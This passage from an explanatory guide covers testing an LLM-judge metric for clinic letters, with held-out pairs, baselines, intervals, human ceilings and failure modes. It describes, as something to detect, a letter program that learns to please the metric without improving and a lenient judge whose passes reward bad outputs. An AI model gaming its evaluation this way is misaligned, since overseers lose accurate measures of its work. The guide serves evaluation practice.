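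For ratings, *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach. The square of this ceiling is the correlation between two repeated rounds of ratings, so if two rounds have a correlation of 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8. But a high ceiling doesn't mean that the clinic asked the right people. In Narayanan's data, the ceiling was about 0.9 for both the experts and the crowdworkers.

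### Testing the clinic's metric

1. **Hold out comparisons.** Before anyone proposes criteria, the clinic sets aside 300 pairs of letters, with no patient's letters on both sides of the split. The test score is the share of these pairs in which the metric gives the preferred letter the higher score. If someone looks at the results and rewrites a judge's prompt, the pairs become training data and the clinic needs new ones.

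2. **Add a crude baseline.** Good choices are "prefer the shorter letter" and a single judge with a one-line prompt. The ten-person study of the binary search had no baseline, which made its 91% agreement hard to interpret.

3. **Give an interval for the difference.** Suppose the metric is right on 216 pairs (72%) and the baseline on 198 (66%). Only the metric is right on 48 pairs, and only the baseline on 30. The difference is 18/300, or 6 points, and its standard error is √(48 + 30 − 18²/300)/300, or 2.9 points. The 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 11.7 points, so the metric is probably better, but perhaps not by enough to justify its cost. If the same letters appear in many pairs, the true interval is wider.

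4. **Estimate the ceiling.** A second member of staff answers the same 300 pairs. If the two answers match on 68%, the ceiling is between 68% and 80%, and a metric at 72% may have little room to improve. Limited attention also lowers the ceiling, so the clinic should first give staff more time on some of the disputed pairs. A score clearly above 80% would suggest that test answers had leaked into training.

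5. **Retest when the model changes.** Ryan and colleagues found that metrics built with one judge model did worse when another model ran them, so the clinic should refit after changing its judge. A new letter-writing program needs new comparisons too, because its letters may differ in ways that the old ones did not.

6. **Retest after optimisation.** Once the clinic has tuned its program to score well on the metric, staff should compare letters from before and after, without knowing which is which. If the metric prefers the new letter in 80% of pairs and staff do so in 50%, the program has learned to please the metric without writing better letters.

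The last step matters because average accuracy doesn't show the direction of a judge's mistakes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) found that judges with similar overall accuracy differed substantially in how often they wrongly passed or failed a citation. Optimising against a lenient judge rewards the bad outputs it passes.

Ryan and colleagues ran an optimisation test on a simulated airline assistant. The assistant solved 60% of 25 test tasks before optimisation, 68% after optimisation against the true measure of success, and 72% after optimisation against AutoMetrics. The 12-point gain with AutoMetrics is only three tasks. AutoMetrics had also learned from the true measure on 200 training runs, so the test does not show whether a metric learned from people's opinions would work as well.

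### What the failures look like

| Failure | What the clinic would see | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted criteria | High accuracy on training pairs, but close to the baseline on held-out ones; the criteria change when it refits on another sample | Use fewer criteria and more varied letters |
| Shared bias | Judges agree with one another more than with staff, and adding judges barely helps | Correct the scores with human labels |
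| Drifting standards | Staff contradict their own earlier answers, mostly in one direction | Agree on the standard, collect new answers and refit |

A reader can sometimes spot overfitted criteria. If the training letters happened to include several good ones about blood tests, a language model might propose "mentions blood tests" as a criterion. In the airline test, two of the five selected metrics had negative weights and were removed automatically. Ryan and colleagues warn that this filtering misses some overfitted criteria and recommend that someone who knows the field read the list of criteria.

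Shared bias is harder to notice because agreement looks reassuring. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot answers containing advertisements. Pairs of judges agreed on about 70% of the items on average, but the majority vote was less accurate than one small model trained on human preferences. Maia Polo and colleagues likewise found that their six judges had similar biases. Reliability models fail here too, as they did when Ben and Carl copied the same chatbot.

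The clinic can detect drifting standards by mixing 50 old pairs into each new round of comparisons. If staff used to repeat 85% of their answers after a few weeks and now repeat 65%, their standards have probably changed. If they still repeat 85% but the metric has become less accurate on new letters, the letters have changed. Showing annotators each other's answers can also change their standards. Narayanan notes that agreement among the summary experts (Krippendorff's α) rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, after they had seen one another's scores. A metric fitted to the first round might seem less accurate on the second even if the summaries and the judge had stayed the same.
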